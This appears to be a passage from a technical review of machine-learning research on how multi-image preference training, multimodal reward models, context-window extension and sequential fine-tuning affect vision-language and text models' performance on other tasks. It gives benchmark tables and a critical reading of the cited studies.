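| POPE | 85.9 → 87.2 | 87.9 → 86.9 |
| MMBench | 64.3 → 63.1 | 81.9 → 80.4 |
| MathVista | 25.4 → 24.4 | 63.3 → 61.7 |
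| AI2D (diagrams) | 55.5 → 54.7 | 81.5 → 81.6 |
| Single-image average | 51.6 → 51.7 | 74.2 → 73.5 |
| Multi-image average (five benchmarks) | 40.4 → 43.4 | 53.6 → 57.9 |

Scores for InternLM-XC2.5, the stronger model, fell on five of the seven single-image benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues concede that there may be a trade-off. Each drop is small and could be noise, but both models' scores fell on MMBench and MathVista, two benchmarks that Shukla and colleagues did not use.

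S2H-DPO changed scores very little on the two single-image benchmarks used to test it. Qwen2.5-VL-7B went from 62.24 to 62.47 on MMStar and from 83.13 to 83.59 on POPE, and the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gained about 0.2 points on each. LLaVA-1.5 lost 0.2 points on POPE, although the paper describes the method as better than the untuned model on every single-image benchmark. These changes are all well within the noise, so they rule out a large loss but not one of a point or two. *Looking Back and Forth* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reports stable or slightly better single-image scores after multi-image DPO combined with a change to how the model attends across images.

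Training on multi-image preference data does not reliably improve a model's answers, even to multi-image questions. When Shukla and colleagues applied MIA-DPO to Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model's multi-image average fell from 65.74 to 58.30, and its BLINK score fell by 13 points. S2H-DPO instead raised the average to 68.24.

Its lead over MIA-DPO on LLaVA-1.5 is less certain. Two thirds of the 1.9-point lead comes from Mantis-Eval, where the gap is eight questions out of 217. The gain for Qwen3-VL is also uncertain, because the paper gives one final score, 53.92, but two starting scores, 51.61 and 47.00, for what appears to be the same test. After training, LLaVA-1.5 could still barely do the search that Level 3 is meant to teach. When asked which of three to five pictures contained an object, it was right 31% of the time, while guessing would be right 20% to 33% of the time.

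Supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone, without the rejected ones, raised LLaVA-1.5's multi-image average from 43.7 to 46.9, about three fifths of the gain from DPO. Shukla and colleagues don't report single-image scores for that run, so it's unclear whether preference training harms single-image performance less than supervised fine-tuning does.

Models may learn little from the images during DPO. *mDPO* (2024) reports that multimodal models performed about as well after DPO on preference data with every image removed. *PEA-DPO* (Wu and Wang, 2026) likewise finds that models often fail to distinguish an image from a version with the crucial content removed. If models learn mainly which wording to prefer, answer style could explain differences that the two studies attribute to the number of images.

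### Supervised training on several images

Supervised fine-tuning can also add multi-image skills with little loss of single-image skills, if the data include enough single images. *LLaVA-Interleave* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) took a model already trained on single images and fine-tuned it on 1.18 million samples of image sets, videos, 3D scenes and single images. The single images made up 26% of the mix and came from the model's earlier training data.

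At 7 billion parameters, the average on multi-image tasks unlike those in training rose from 29.4 to 42.8. The average on six single-image benchmarks rose from 59.8 to 60.5 at half a billion parameters and from 72.3 to 73.3 at 7 billion, but fell from 77.2 to 76.4 at 14 billion, with drops of 0.9 to 1.5 points on five of the six. This conflicts with the video experiments, which suggested that larger models are better protected. As with LLaVA-OneVision, every run included single images, so their contribution to these results is unknown.

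In an outside test on visual maths problems, most models did much better when the pictures and text were combined in one image than when they were given separately. The resulting model, LLaVA-Interleave-7B, did 17.6% worse with the combined image, according to *Benchmarking Multimodal Mathematical Reasoning with Explicit Visual Dependency* (2025). The test did not include the starting model, so it does not show that training caused a loss.

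Li and colleagues then added a round of DPO to the 7-billion-parameter model. Its score for detailed video descriptions rose from 3.57 to 3.90, but its accuracy fell slightly on all three video question-answering benchmarks, by 0.8 points on MVBench and 0.3 on the other two.

### Reward models that judge text and images

Developers who use a reward model for reinforcement learning have to decide whether one model should judge answers for every input type. The usual design replaces the part of a language model that predicts words with a small network that outputs a score r. Training on pairs of a preferred answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻ minimises −log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), which has the same form as the DPO loss but uses no reference model.

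Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *BaseReward*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B as a reward model on eleven preference datasets, one at a time. They measured how often each version ranked two answers correctly on multimodal and text-only benchmarks. These are the averages for some of the datasets:

| Training pairs | Type | Multimodal judging | Text judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Reward | Multimodal | 74.0 | 71.2 |
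| RLAIF-V | Multimodal | 65.1 | 67.1 |
| MMPR | Multimodal | 64.0 | 64.7 |
| Ultra-Hard | Text | 71.5 | 76.9 |
| Olmo-2 | Text | 69.8 | 75.2 |
| SHP | Text | 54.9 | 61.8 |

Training on text pairs alone produced a better multimodal reward model than training on four of the five multimodal datasets. But on pairs that test for hallucination, reward models trained on text scored only around 60%, while those trained on RLAIF-V and MMPR scored 92.4% and 95.5%. Text preferences evidently teach a model to recognise sound reasoning, but not to tell whether an answer matches the image. On safety, the content of the data mattered more than the input type. The reward model trained on R1-Reward chose the better answer in 38.2% of safety pairs, which is below chance, compared with 97.7% for MMPR and 94.7% for Tulu-3, a text dataset.

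Zhang and colleagues found no transfer in the other direction, from multimodal pairs to text judging. They trained one reward model on the seven most useful datasets and another on only the four text datasets among them, and the first judged text no better than the second. Text-only language models trained on the same text pairs did better than both. The team therefore recommends using one reward model for text inputs and another for multimodal inputs during training, as Xiaomi's MiMo-VL does. *Omni-Reward* (2025) instead trains a single reward model on 317,000 pairs that cover text, image and video tasks.

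A single reward model can also cause cross-input regression. The version trained on all seven datasets ranked 81.0% of multimodal pairs correctly and 74.8% of text pairs. In reinforcement learning, a wrong ranking pushes the model towards the worse answer. If a quarter of the rankings on text are wrong, and the errors favour a particular fault such as padding, text answers can get worse while image answers improve. This can happen even if the gradients for text and images do not conflict, because the errors are in the scores. A reward model that scores all image answers too high is less of a problem. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the method the team used, compares each answer only with others to the same prompt, so a constant bonus cancels out.

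The team's reinforcement learning run does not show whether this happens. With BaseReward alone providing the reward, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL rose from 54.7 to 56.3 on MMStar and fell from 61.8 to 60.9 on MathVista. Giving full reward to exact matches with the known answer, and using BaseReward only for the rest, raised MathVista to 64.3. All the benchmarks involved images, so they did not measure any effect on text.

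*MSRL* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether text preferences help multimodal judging. Its reward model, built on InternVL3.5-8B, writes out its reasoning before naming the better answer. The model first trains on text, with 40,000 worked examples and then reinforcement learning on 400,000 preference pairs. Next, it trains on about 20,000 pairs in which captions replace the images or videos, and learns to apply the same reasoning to the original images and videos. It finishes with reinforcement learning on 20,000 multimodal pairs.

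On VL-RewardBench, a test of multimodal judging, the model scored 75.9%, compared with 66.6% for a similar model trained only on the multimodal pairs. Without the text stage, the score was 68.8%. Removing that stage also made training much shorter, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of text, but it agrees with the BaseReward results. The gains, 18.2 points on general questions and only 3.7 on hallucination, also agree with those results.

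Wang and colleagues mixed earlier text pairs into the caption stage to keep the model from forgetting what it learned from text. The evidence that this helped is weak. Accuracy at judging captioned images was 74.6% with captions alone, 73.8% with equal parts captions and text, and 75.5% with four parts captions to one part text. Wang and colleagues did not test the finished model on ordinary text conversations, where BaseReward's results suggest that a multimodal judge is most likely to fall short.

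## Training for long inputs and performance on short ones

Each image adds tokens to a prompt, and a model can process only as many tokens as fit in its context window. Developers usually extend the window through continued pre-training on much longer passages of raw text, which normally comes before post-training. This continued pre-training has often lowered scores on short inputs, but in one experiment, supervised fine-tuning on long examples led to better short-input scores than fine-tuning on short examples.

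### How developers extend a context window

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens. The model compares a vector from the current token (the query) with a vector from each earlier token (the key) and takes most information from the tokens that match best. Most open models encode word order with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which splits both vectors into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair. At position m, pair i turns by the angle mθᵢ, where

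θᵢ = b^(−2i/d).

Here d is the length of the vectors, i runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and b is a large number called the base. Since both vectors turn, the match between tokens at positions m and n depends on (m − n)θᵢ, and therefore on the distance between them. The first pair turns by one radian per token. With a base of 1 million, the last pair turns by only about a millionth of a radian per token, so it covers a small range of angles even over a long text. An input longer than the window produces angles that did not occur in training, and the model's answers get worse.

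One solution, position interpolation, divides every position by a constant, such as 4 for a window four times as long. The other raises the base b, which leaves the first pair unchanged and slows the rest, the last pair most of all. The last pair turns by b^(−(d−2)/d) per token, so multiplying b by t^(d/(d−2)) divides that angle by t, and the pair covers the same range of angles over a window t times as long. For t = 4 and d = 128, the multiplier is 4.09. In *Training Long-Context Vision-Language Models Effectively with Generalization Beyond 128K Context*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) multiplied the base by 4, from 1 million to 4 million, to extend Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 32K to 128K tokens.

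Both methods also affect short inputs. After interpolation by 4, two words 40 places apart get the angles that two words 10 places apart had before. The weights still fit the old angles, so continued pre-training has to adapt them to the new ones.

### Drift and forgetting in continued pre-training

*LongReD* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the losses on short text to two causes. One is distribution drift, a change in the vectors the model computes for the same text (its hidden states). The other is that the model forgets what it learned from short text.

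To measure drift, they ran Llama-3-8B, an open text model from Meta with an 8K window, on 1,000 texts that fit this window. They compared its hidden states with those of extended versions, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. Raising the base for a 32K window lowered the similarity to 0.92, and continued pre-training on a billion tokens partly restored it, to 0.95. For a 128K window, the similarity fell to 0.83 and recovered to 0.94.

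Greater drift also accompanied lower scores. Dong and colleagues trained several versions of the model on the same amount of text, in passages of the same length, changing only the base of the position encoding. With a base of 5 million, similarity was 0.943 and the MMLU score was 62.2, compared with 64.8 for the original model. With an extreme base of 5 × 10²⁰, similarity was 0.856 and the MMLU score was 56.5. The change in base must have caused the extra loss, but it is less certain that it did so by altering the hidden states, because a larger base could lower similarity and the MMLU score separately.

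The evidence for forgetting comes from checkpoints saved during training. Scores on four short benchmarks recovered in roughly the first 32 steps, as the model adapted to the new angles, then declined as training on long text continued. When short texts replaced half of the long ones, the final score on PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, rose from 74.1 to 78.2, while the MMLU score rose by only half a point.

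### Keeping the model close to its original state

*LongReD* tries to preserve short-text performance by adding two losses to continued pre-training, both using the original model as a teacher. For the first, both models read the same 1,024-token text, and training pulls the new model's hidden states towards the teacher's at six layers, chosen mainly because their attention had changed most. For the second, both models read a text that fits the original window, but the new model receives position numbers with gaps, so that the last token is at the end of the extended window. Training then pulls the new model's final-layer output towards the teacher's, which is meant to carry short-text skills over to distant positions.

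The results for a 32K window are below. The short average covers 17 benchmarks in five categories, and RULER tests retrieval and reasoning in long text. The results in the last two rows come from the same texts.

| Continued pre-training of Llama-3-8B | Short average | Coding | Reading comprehension | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.16 | 41.20 | 63.78 | – |
| Long texts only | 51.00 | 29.32 | 60.98 | 82.80 |
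| Mixed lengths, no teacher | 45.86 | 27.40 | 34.65 | 85.04 |
| Mixed lengths, LongReD | 54.85 | 39.90 | 62.84 | 84.98 |

A model trained with LongReD kept 99.4% of the original model's average score on short-text benchmarks, compared with 92.5% for a model trained only on long texts. Half of the second model's loss came from HumanEval, a set of 164 small programming problems, where its score fell from 34.8 to 14.0. Its score on MBPP, a similar test, fell only from 48.3 to 44.6. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts included none, so training on long texts may have harmed the model's ability to answer in the expected format more than its ability to program.

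The collapse in reading comprehension scores after plain mixing also looks like a problem with the form of the model's answers. Scores fell from 72.1 to 0.9 on SQuAD and from 53.2 to 0.2 on DROP, both graded by word overlap with the correct answer, but they fell only 3 points on TriviaQA and not at all on BoolQ. A model that could no longer understand a paragraph would be unlikely to do so well on those two. The teacher evidently preserved the model's way of answering as well as its knowledge.

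At 128K, the method scored higher on short text than training on long texts alone, but lower on RULER. Its two variants, which place the gaps differently, scored 54.03 and 53.85 on short text, compared with 50.14 for long-text training, and 64.93 and 68.41 on RULER, compared with 69.70. At 32K, increasing the length of the texts used for the first distillation loss from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens lowered the RULER score from 84.98 to 75.54 and did not improve short-text performance overall.

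A simpler method, training only the attention weights on long texts without a teacher, did nearly as well as LongReD at 32K. It averaged 53.8 on short-text tasks, recovering about two thirds of the short-text loss, and scored 85.86 on RULER, slightly above LongReD.

### Supervised fine-tuning on long examples

In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) studied post-training instead. They started from a version of Llama-3-8B whose context window had already been extended to 512K tokens through continued pre-training. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of five instruction datasets, using a billion tokens per copy, and tested every version on nine short benchmarks.

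| Fine-tuning data | Tokens per example | Average of nine | GSM8K (maths) | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 568 | 53.41 | 54.69 | 32.92 |
| Tulu-v2 | 1,759 | 57.48 | 62.50 | 49.39 |
| LongAlpaca | 9,358 | 58.20 | 68.75 | 48.78 |
| ChatQA2 | 9,548 | 58.33 | 68.75 | 44.51 |
| LongMIT | 78,716 | 57.83 | 59.38 | 54.27 |

All three long datasets gave higher averages than both short ones, but the best long dataset leads the better short one by only 0.85 points. The two short datasets are 4 points apart. The datasets differ in content as well as length, and no run used the same questions with and without long documents. All five maths scores are multiples of 1/64, which suggests that each comes from a sample of 64 questions and has a standard error of about 6 points.

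Zheng and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with one another and gave no score for the model before fine-tuning. Their results therefore don't show whether long examples improved its short-input performance or only damaged it less than short examples did.

They propose that long examples force the model to find scattered pieces of information, which trains attention to retrieve better. To test this, they swapped parts between the UltraChat and ChatQA2 models. Giving the UltraChat model the ChatQA2 model's attention weights raised its GSM8K score from 54.7 to 67.8, and the reverse swap lowered the ChatQA2 model's score from 68.8 to 65.2. They also swapped the feed-forward networks, the parts of each layer that process tokens one at a time and that researchers associate with stored facts. This raised the UltraChat model's score on questions about capital cities from 90.6% to 92.9%. These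 swaps show that the gain is present in both parts, but UltraChat was by far the weaker of the two short datasets, so the same experiment with Tulu-v2 might have shown a much smaller effect.

Training on long examples also made the model rely too heavily on its input. One test prompt stated that Shijiazhuang, a Chinese city, was a new city in the USA, then asked whether it was in China. On questions like this, the model trained on UltraChat was right 99.8% of the time and the one trained on ChatQA2 50%, no better than guessing. The gap was smaller for other subjects: 77% against 48% for sport, and 59% against 34% for technology. Relying on the input over memorized facts is useful when the input is a contract, but it makes the model easier to mislead with a false document. Mixing the two datasets produced models between these extremes. An equal mix did best on GSM8K, while ChatQA2 alone did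 best on MMLU.

### What short data costs in long-document skill

The training that Wang and colleagues call continued pre-training has features of both pre-training and post-training. They changed the position encoding, as in ordinary context-window extension, but they started from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B and trained it on questions and answers. Another model wrote each question from 8 to 15 pages of a PDF, and the team then paired the question with images of the whole document, usually 32 to 50 pages.

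When the team trained the model to transcribe whole documents instead, its score on long-document questions fell from 50.59 to 33.17. Supervised fine-tuning on ordinary instructions then raised the score to 53.84, so the model had probably lost the habit of answering questions, which would explain much of the drop.

To test how well models kept their short-input skills, they replaced part of the long data with short instruction data from LLaVA-OneVision, keeping the total at 5 billion tokens. The exchange rate in the last column is the number of long-document points lost for each short-input point gained, relative to training with no short data.

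| Share of short data | Short-input average | Long-document average | Exchange rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66.47 | 50.59 | – |
| 0% | 65.48 | 57.70 | – |
| 20% | 66.53 | 55.57 | 2.0 |
| 40% | 66.14 | 57.01 | 1.0 |
| 60% | 66.05 | 56.95 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 66.17 | 56.60 | 1.6 |

Training on long documents alone raised scores by 7.1 points on long inputs and lowered them by 1.0 on short ones. Adding 20% short data recovered the lost point but lowered scores on long documents by 2.13 points, about two points lost for each point gained. With 40% short data, the ratio was about one to one.

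The long-document score fell sharply at 20% short data and then recovered, whereas a real trade-off should make it fall steadily as short data replace long. The 20% run may have been unlucky, since two fifths of its drop came from one of six component scores and each setting appears to have been run only once. The starting score of 57.70 is also probably somewhat too high, because Wang and colleagues tried six proportions of question types and kept the one that scored highest on this same test. The other five scored between 55.73 and 57.27. The true trade-off could therefore be much smaller than two to one.

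The short-input average understates the losses on some benchmarks. With no short data in training, RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs, rose from 68.8 to 72.7, while the other five benchmarks fell by 2.0 points on average. MMMU fell from 53.0 to 49.3 and OCRBench from 88.1 to 85.5. Adding 20% short data restored MMMU fully and OCRBench mostly, but MathVista stayed about 2 points below its starting score. All six benchmarks use images, so the experiment did not measure performance on short text-only questions. It also did not test refusals of harmful requests.

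Long-document training also helped with video, although the data contained no video. Video-MME scores rose from 65.1 to 67.8, and scores on MLVU, a benchmark of longer videos, rose from 70.2 to 73.6. On web pages of 128K tokens, retrieval rose from 11.3 to 57.8, but counting fell from 16.3 to 8.7. In Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, long-input retrieval got worse while coding and vision improved.

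### Storing facts or reading them

Drift and forgetting both damage a model that has already learned from short text. In *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, Uzunoglu, Van Durme and Khashabi (2026) propose a different kind of harm. If the answer to a training example is in the input, the model can lower its loss by reading it there, so training does less to store the answer in the model's weights. The model then does worse when the input doesn't contain the answer.

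The first test used pretraining from scratch, with no window extension. Models with 20 million to 750 million parameters were trained on 10 billion tokens from long books, with windows from 512 to 32,768 tokens. On multiple-choice questions without supporting text, and on the language-understanding benchmark SuperGLUE, scores rose up to a window of about 2,048 tokens and then fell at all four model sizes. The models predicted ordinary text best with a window of about 8,192 tokens. Each setting was run from three to five random starts.

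Since each model used the same window size throughout, a change of position encoding can't explain the decline. Sequence length can't explain it either. When Uzunoglu and colleagues filled the long windows with unrelated 512-token pieces from different books, text prediction didn't change as the window grew. However, they ran that control only on the two smallest models, and even their largest is far smaller than the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in the other experiments.

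A short proof supports the idea. Let I_k(ρ) be the least information about the task that the weights must hold for a model with a window of k tokens to reach an error of ρ or lower. A model with a longer window m can ignore the extra tokens and do exactly what the shorter-window model does. It therefore never needs to store more:

I_m(ρ) ≤ I_k(ρ) for k < m.

The inequality implies that storing less can be enough. It doesn't guarantee that training will find a solution that stores less, so the experiments are needed to test this.

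The same group then fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3, a text model, to study post-training. They used exam questions in health, economics, law and psychology, always with eight short documents in front of the question. None, four or all eight of the documents were on the question's subject. On new questions without documents, models trained with eight relevant documents were 1.7 to 6.3 points less accurate than models trained with none. The difference in accuracy between helpful and misleading documents grew by 18 to 43 points. Putting eight irrelevant documents in front of the test questions, to match the training format, did not restore the lost accuracy.

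This is good evidence that relevant text in training changes what a model learns, but the inputs had at most 1,024 tokens, so it is not evidence about length. In further runs, training only the attention weights made the model more easily misled by false documents than training only the feed-forward networks did. That fits the idea that models use attention to read facts from the input and feed-forward networks to store facts.

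Released models show a similar pattern. Uzunoglu and colleagues used short tests to compare long- and short-window versions of Microsoft's Phi-3 and of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. The long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 24 comparisons. Drift or forgetting could equally have caused these losses, because both families got their long windows by extending shorter ones.

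### Why the results disagree

*LongReD* and *When Long Helps Short* seem to contradict each other. The amount of data and the choice of short tasks cannot be the main reason, because both experiments used about a billion tokens on models derived from Llama-3-8B, and all nine of Zheng and colleagues' benchmarks are among the 17 that Dong and colleagues used. However, the experiments covered different stages of training. Dong and colleagues changed the position encoding and trained on raw text, whereas Zheng and colleagues started from a model that had already been extended to handle long inputs, so any drift was present in all five of their runs. The two teams also used different baselines. Both findings could be right if long fine-tuning examples lower a model's short-input scores but still leave it ahead of one trained on short examples.

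The experiment on Qwen2.5-VL suggests that the form of the data matters at least as much as the training stage. It changed the position encoding and used five times as many tokens as *LongReD*, yet the short-input average fell by only 1.5% of its starting value, compared with 7.5% in *LongReD*. Training on questions and answers probably helped preserve the model's way of responding, which training on raw text does not. However, the peak learning rate was also half as high and the tests were different, so the comparison isn't conclusive.

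More training doesn't have a consistent effect either. Scores in *LongReD* declined as training went on, but Dong and colleagues note that earlier projects with over 100 billion tokens found some short-text abilities largely unaffected or even improved. Runs of that size can include far more varied data, and the mix may matter more than the amount. But simply mixing in short texts can also hurt performance. In *LongReD*, it sharply lowered two reading-comprehension scores that training on long texts alone had left mostly intact.

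The choice of short task matters most for the claim about stored facts. Uzunoglu and colleagues found that training with relevant documents weakened answers from memory, while Zheng and colleagues found that training on long examples slightly improved them on capital cities and on MMLU. The results probably differ because Llama-3 had learned the capitals in pretraining, whereas the Qwen3 models were fine-tuned on the subjects they were tested on, with the answers available in the documents. Both groups agree that such training makes a model more likely to accept a false statement in its input, which the short-input averages would not show.

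## One fine-tuning run compared with several in a row

Most experiments so far tested a model before and after a single stage of training, but developers usually train in several stages. A model often loses little of its earlier ability in a single fine-tuning run with a low learning rate or a small adapter. Several runs in a row can do far more damage, even when each is harmless alone. Part of the loss is a change in how the model answers, which later training can reverse, but the model often doesn't regain skills it learned one run earlier.

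### Tuning on ImageNet

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning MLLMs Without Forgetting Is Easier Than You Think*, argue that forgetting is mostly avoidable. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, which they turned into multiple-choice questions. Each question asked for the class of the image and offered the correct label and three similar wrong ones. The tests then crossed familiar and unfamiliar questions with familiar and unfamiliar images:

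| | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar question (the class of the image) | New ImageNet photographs | Flowers, cars and other collections |
| Unfamiliar question | ImageWikiQA, on facts about the object in an ImageNet photograph | MMMU and VMCBench, two general tests |

The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, made most of the difference:

| Trained part | Learning rate | ImageNet accuracy (%) | Change on unfamiliar questions and images |
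|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80.1 | – |
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁵ | 91.6 | −33.6 |
| Language model, all weights | 10⁻⁶ | 91.4 | −1.5 |
| Language model, LoRA | 10⁻⁴ | 91.1 | −3.0 |
| Vision encoder | 10⁻⁶ | 91.0 | +0.5 |

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth removed nearly all of the damage and lowered the score on the task itself by only 0.2 points. At the lower rate, Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost nothing on unfamiliar questions and images, though the older LLaVA-1.5-7B lost 3.7 points. All these tests used single-letter answers, the same format as the ImageNet training, so they could not show whether the models had become worse at writing longer answers.

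The one failure came with unfamiliar questions about familiar images. ImageWikiQA asks, for example, where the animal in a photograph lives, and accuracy fell from 53.4% to 43.0% even at the low rate. (The paper's summary table shows a small gain here, but that column appears to be mislabelled, since its figures match those for familiar questions about unfamiliar images.)

Li and colleagues suspected that the model was still trying to name the object. To check, they replaced one wrong option in each question with the object's name. Before fine-tuning, this change lowered accuracy from 53.3% to 42.1%. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy from 43.0% to 5.6%, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The model had evidently learned to pick the name whatever the question was. That does not fully explain the drop in accuracy on the original questions, where the name wasn't among the options.

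Results from training with other data mixed in support the same explanation for both losses. When half of the examples came from LLaVA-665K, a broad set of instructions, accuracy on ImageWikiQA rose markedly and accuracy on ImageNet changed by no more than about a point. Adding flower photographs with the usual question about their class barely helped. Adding questions about text in images helped more, so the training data seems to have needed varied questions but not images resembling ImageNet.

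### When a changed answer format looks like forgetting

Zhai, Tong and colleagues (2023) found a similar habit in one of the first studies of the subject, *Investigating the Catastrophic Forgetting in Multimodal Large Language Models*, an early version of the LLaVA study described above. They fine-tuned LLaVA on pictures of handwritten digits, then showed it an aeroplane and asked it to choose one of ten classes, such as bird or ship. The model answered "The airplane is 8." It had recognised the aeroplane but still gave the kind of answer it had learned from the digits.

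Results also depended on which weights Zhai and colleagues trained. The early gains on other image datasets came when they trained only the small network between the image encoder and the language model. When they also trained the language model with LoRA, results on other datasets fell after the first pass.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, tracked such a shift as they trained LLaVA-OneVision-7B on five tasks in a row: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. After each stage, they tested the model on eight other benchmarks covering charts, documents, diagrams and everyday scenes. The table gives scores for one order of the tasks.

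| Latest training stage | Eight other benchmarks, all weights trained | Medical questions, all weights trained | Eight other benchmarks, attention only trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.4 | 36.3 | 76.4 |
| Birds | 76.5 | 34.8 | 76.7 |
| Counting | 62.7 | 3.7 | 76.3 |
| Medical questions | 73.9 | 63.6 | 76.3 |
| Text in photographs | 74.1 | 59.8 | 76.9 |
| Clocks | 65.5 | 58.6 | 76.5 |

Training on counting lowered the average on the other benchmarks by 13.8 points, and training on about 20,000 medical questions then restored 11.2 of them. Accuracy on diagrams fell from 81.4% to 57.9% after the counting stage and rose to 80.4% after the medical stage. A model is unlikely to relearn how to read diagrams from pathology questions, so most of that ability must have survived the counting stage.

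Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model had instead developed a bias towards numbers. They asked it to describe 100 images and recorded, at each position in its description, the highest probability it gave to any of 38 number tokens. The average rose sharply during training on counting and fell again during training on medical questions. Across checkpoints and training methods, higher averages were associated with lower scores on the other benchmarks (rank correlation −0.84). When asked to describe a pair of boots, one version of the model wrote "There are 2 boots that are grey and orange."

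The correlation does not show that the bias caused the losses, but changing which weights to train gives more direct evidence. The feed-forward network in each layer computes

W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x),

where x is the token's vector, φ is a fixed function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The gate and up matrices detect patterns in x. The down matrix turns the result into a change to the token's vector, from which the model eventually predicts the next token. If forgetting is largely a bias in those predictions, freezing the down matrix should reduce it. The results below are averages over three orders of the five tasks:

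| Trained part of LLaVA-OneVision | Gain on the task in training | Final change on eight other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | +29.9 | −27.4 |
| Vision encoder | +9.6 | −10.8 |
| Whole language model | +31.8 | −23.3 |
| Feed-forward networks | +31.1 | −15.7 |
| Gate and up matrices only | +30.5 | −2.1 |
| Attention matrices only | +24.9 | −0.6 |

Freezing the down matrices reduced learning by 0.6 points and prevented most of the forgetting. Freezing the last five layers of the language model, which contributed most to the change in its predictions, also prevented much of the performance drop after fine-tuning on counting.

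The recipe works less consistently on other models. Training only the attention matrices raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's other scores by 0.6 points but lowered LLaVA-NeXT's by 7.7, compared with a drop of 32 when all of LLaVA-NeXT's weights were trained. The learning rate for LLaVA-OneVision's language model was 5 × 10⁻⁶, five times the rate that Li and colleagues found safe for other models. A lower rate might have prevented some of the damage, but Zhu and colleagues did not report results at different rates.

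Recovery also depends on the training stages that follow. Clock training came last and lowered the average again, to 65.5. In another order, clock training came earlier and the scores recovered afterwards. A developer who stops after training a model on a very narrow form of answer may therefore release a model that still has most of its abilities but often fails to use them.

### A single run on Janus-Pro

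Janus-Pro-7B predicts both text and image tokens with one backbone, so training it to generate images could make its text worse. Colasurdo and colleagues trained a separate LoRA adapter for each of five targets: English poetry, Welsh Wikipedia, medical abstracts, an anime style and line sketches.

After a single run, abilities outside the training target stayed close to their starting level. Training on the anime style changed perplexity on English Wikipedia from 13.71 to 13.78, with a standard error of 0.21. Scores on MMLU, POPE and MME stayed within noise for adapters of very different sizes. Training on the line sketches caused the largest shift, lowering MME from 1,785 to 1,713 points, about 1.6 standard errors of the difference.

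Mixing text into image training did not always preserve the model's English. When Colasurdo and colleagues alternated image training with 320 passages of text, perplexity on other English text rose to about 48 in one run and 55 in another. With 7,672 passages, it was 12.5. The model had probably overfitted to the small set, so a developer who mixes in old data to prevent forgetting needs enough of it to avoid overfitting.

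Training on Welsh text also did little to help the model draw from Welsh prompts. On a measure of how well a picture matches its description, English prompts scored 26.3. Welsh prompts scored 10.7 before training and 11.1 after, closing 3% of the gap.

### When a null result counts

If a model already handles the training data well, training barely needs to change it, so finding no forgetting afterwards proves little. Colasurdo and colleagues therefore count such a result only if training meaningfully changed the model.

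The researchers compared possible text targets by dividing the original model's perplexity on each one by its perplexity on ordinary English. The ratio was 4.0 for poetry, 2.3 for Welsh and 1.2 for medical abstracts. They rejected English written in a substitution cipher, which had a ratio of 10.3, because the model could have learned the cipher's table without learning a language. Klingon had a slightly higher ratio than Welsh, but there was too little Klingon text to tell learning from memorisation.

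They also measured how far each run moved the weights:

relative change = ‖ΔW‖ / ‖W‖.

W stands for the original weights and ΔW for the change the adapter adds. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The Welsh adapter's 1.9% therefore means the root-mean-square change was about a fiftieth of the root-mean-square size of the weights. The figure ranged from 0.6% to 1.9% across the main single runs.

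This measure can show that a run changed something, but not whether the change was useful or harmful. Of the three texts, poetry had the highest perplexity ratio and moved the weights least. An image run with a penalty on matching the original model's raw outputs moved the weights by 1.14% yet transferred almost none of the anime style. The direction of a change matters, so a developer also needs to report how much of the target the model learned.

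The same rule applies to the ImageNet study. Qwen2.5-VL-3B answered 80% of the ImageNet questions correctly before any training, so ImageNet was a fairly easy target. A further experiment on microscope images of blood cells is more convincing because accuracy rose from 18%, barely above chance with six options per question, to 84%, while the score on unfamiliar questions and images fell by only 0.6 points.

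The tests must also be able to detect damage. Colasurdo and colleagues could show that their tests did so only after they had caused damage by training the same adapter several times in a row.

### Three runs in a row

In each sequence, a run on the anime style came between two runs on text. Each run continued training the adapter from the previous one, and all runs used the same settings. The first three columns of results give perplexity, where lower is better.

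| Latest run | Welsh | Medical abstracts | English | MMLU (%) | POPE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7 | 12.8 | 13.71 | 48.1 | 87.5 |
| First sequence: Welsh | 9.56 | 12.07 | 12.16 | 47.7 | 87.0 |
| then anime | 4,634 | 140.2 | 229.8 | 47.2 | 87.3 |
| then medical | 40.80 | 8.67 | 12.14 | 47.7 | 87.3 |
| Second sequence: medical | 40.77 | 8.67 | 11.87 | 48.1 | 86.8 |
| then anime | 279,441 | 13,513 | 1,950 | 44.0 | 81.9 |
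| then Welsh | 9.64 | 10.91 | 12.37 | 46.5 | 87.3 |

Image training barely affected English when it started from the original model, but after the Welsh run it raised English perplexity from 12.16 to 229.8 and Welsh perplexity from 9.56 to 4,634. The final Welsh perplexity was over a hundred times higher than before the model had seen any Welsh. In the second sequence, the POPE score fell by about five standard errors, which shows that the benchmark can detect serious damage. In the first sequence, however, POPE and MMLU scores both stayed flat.

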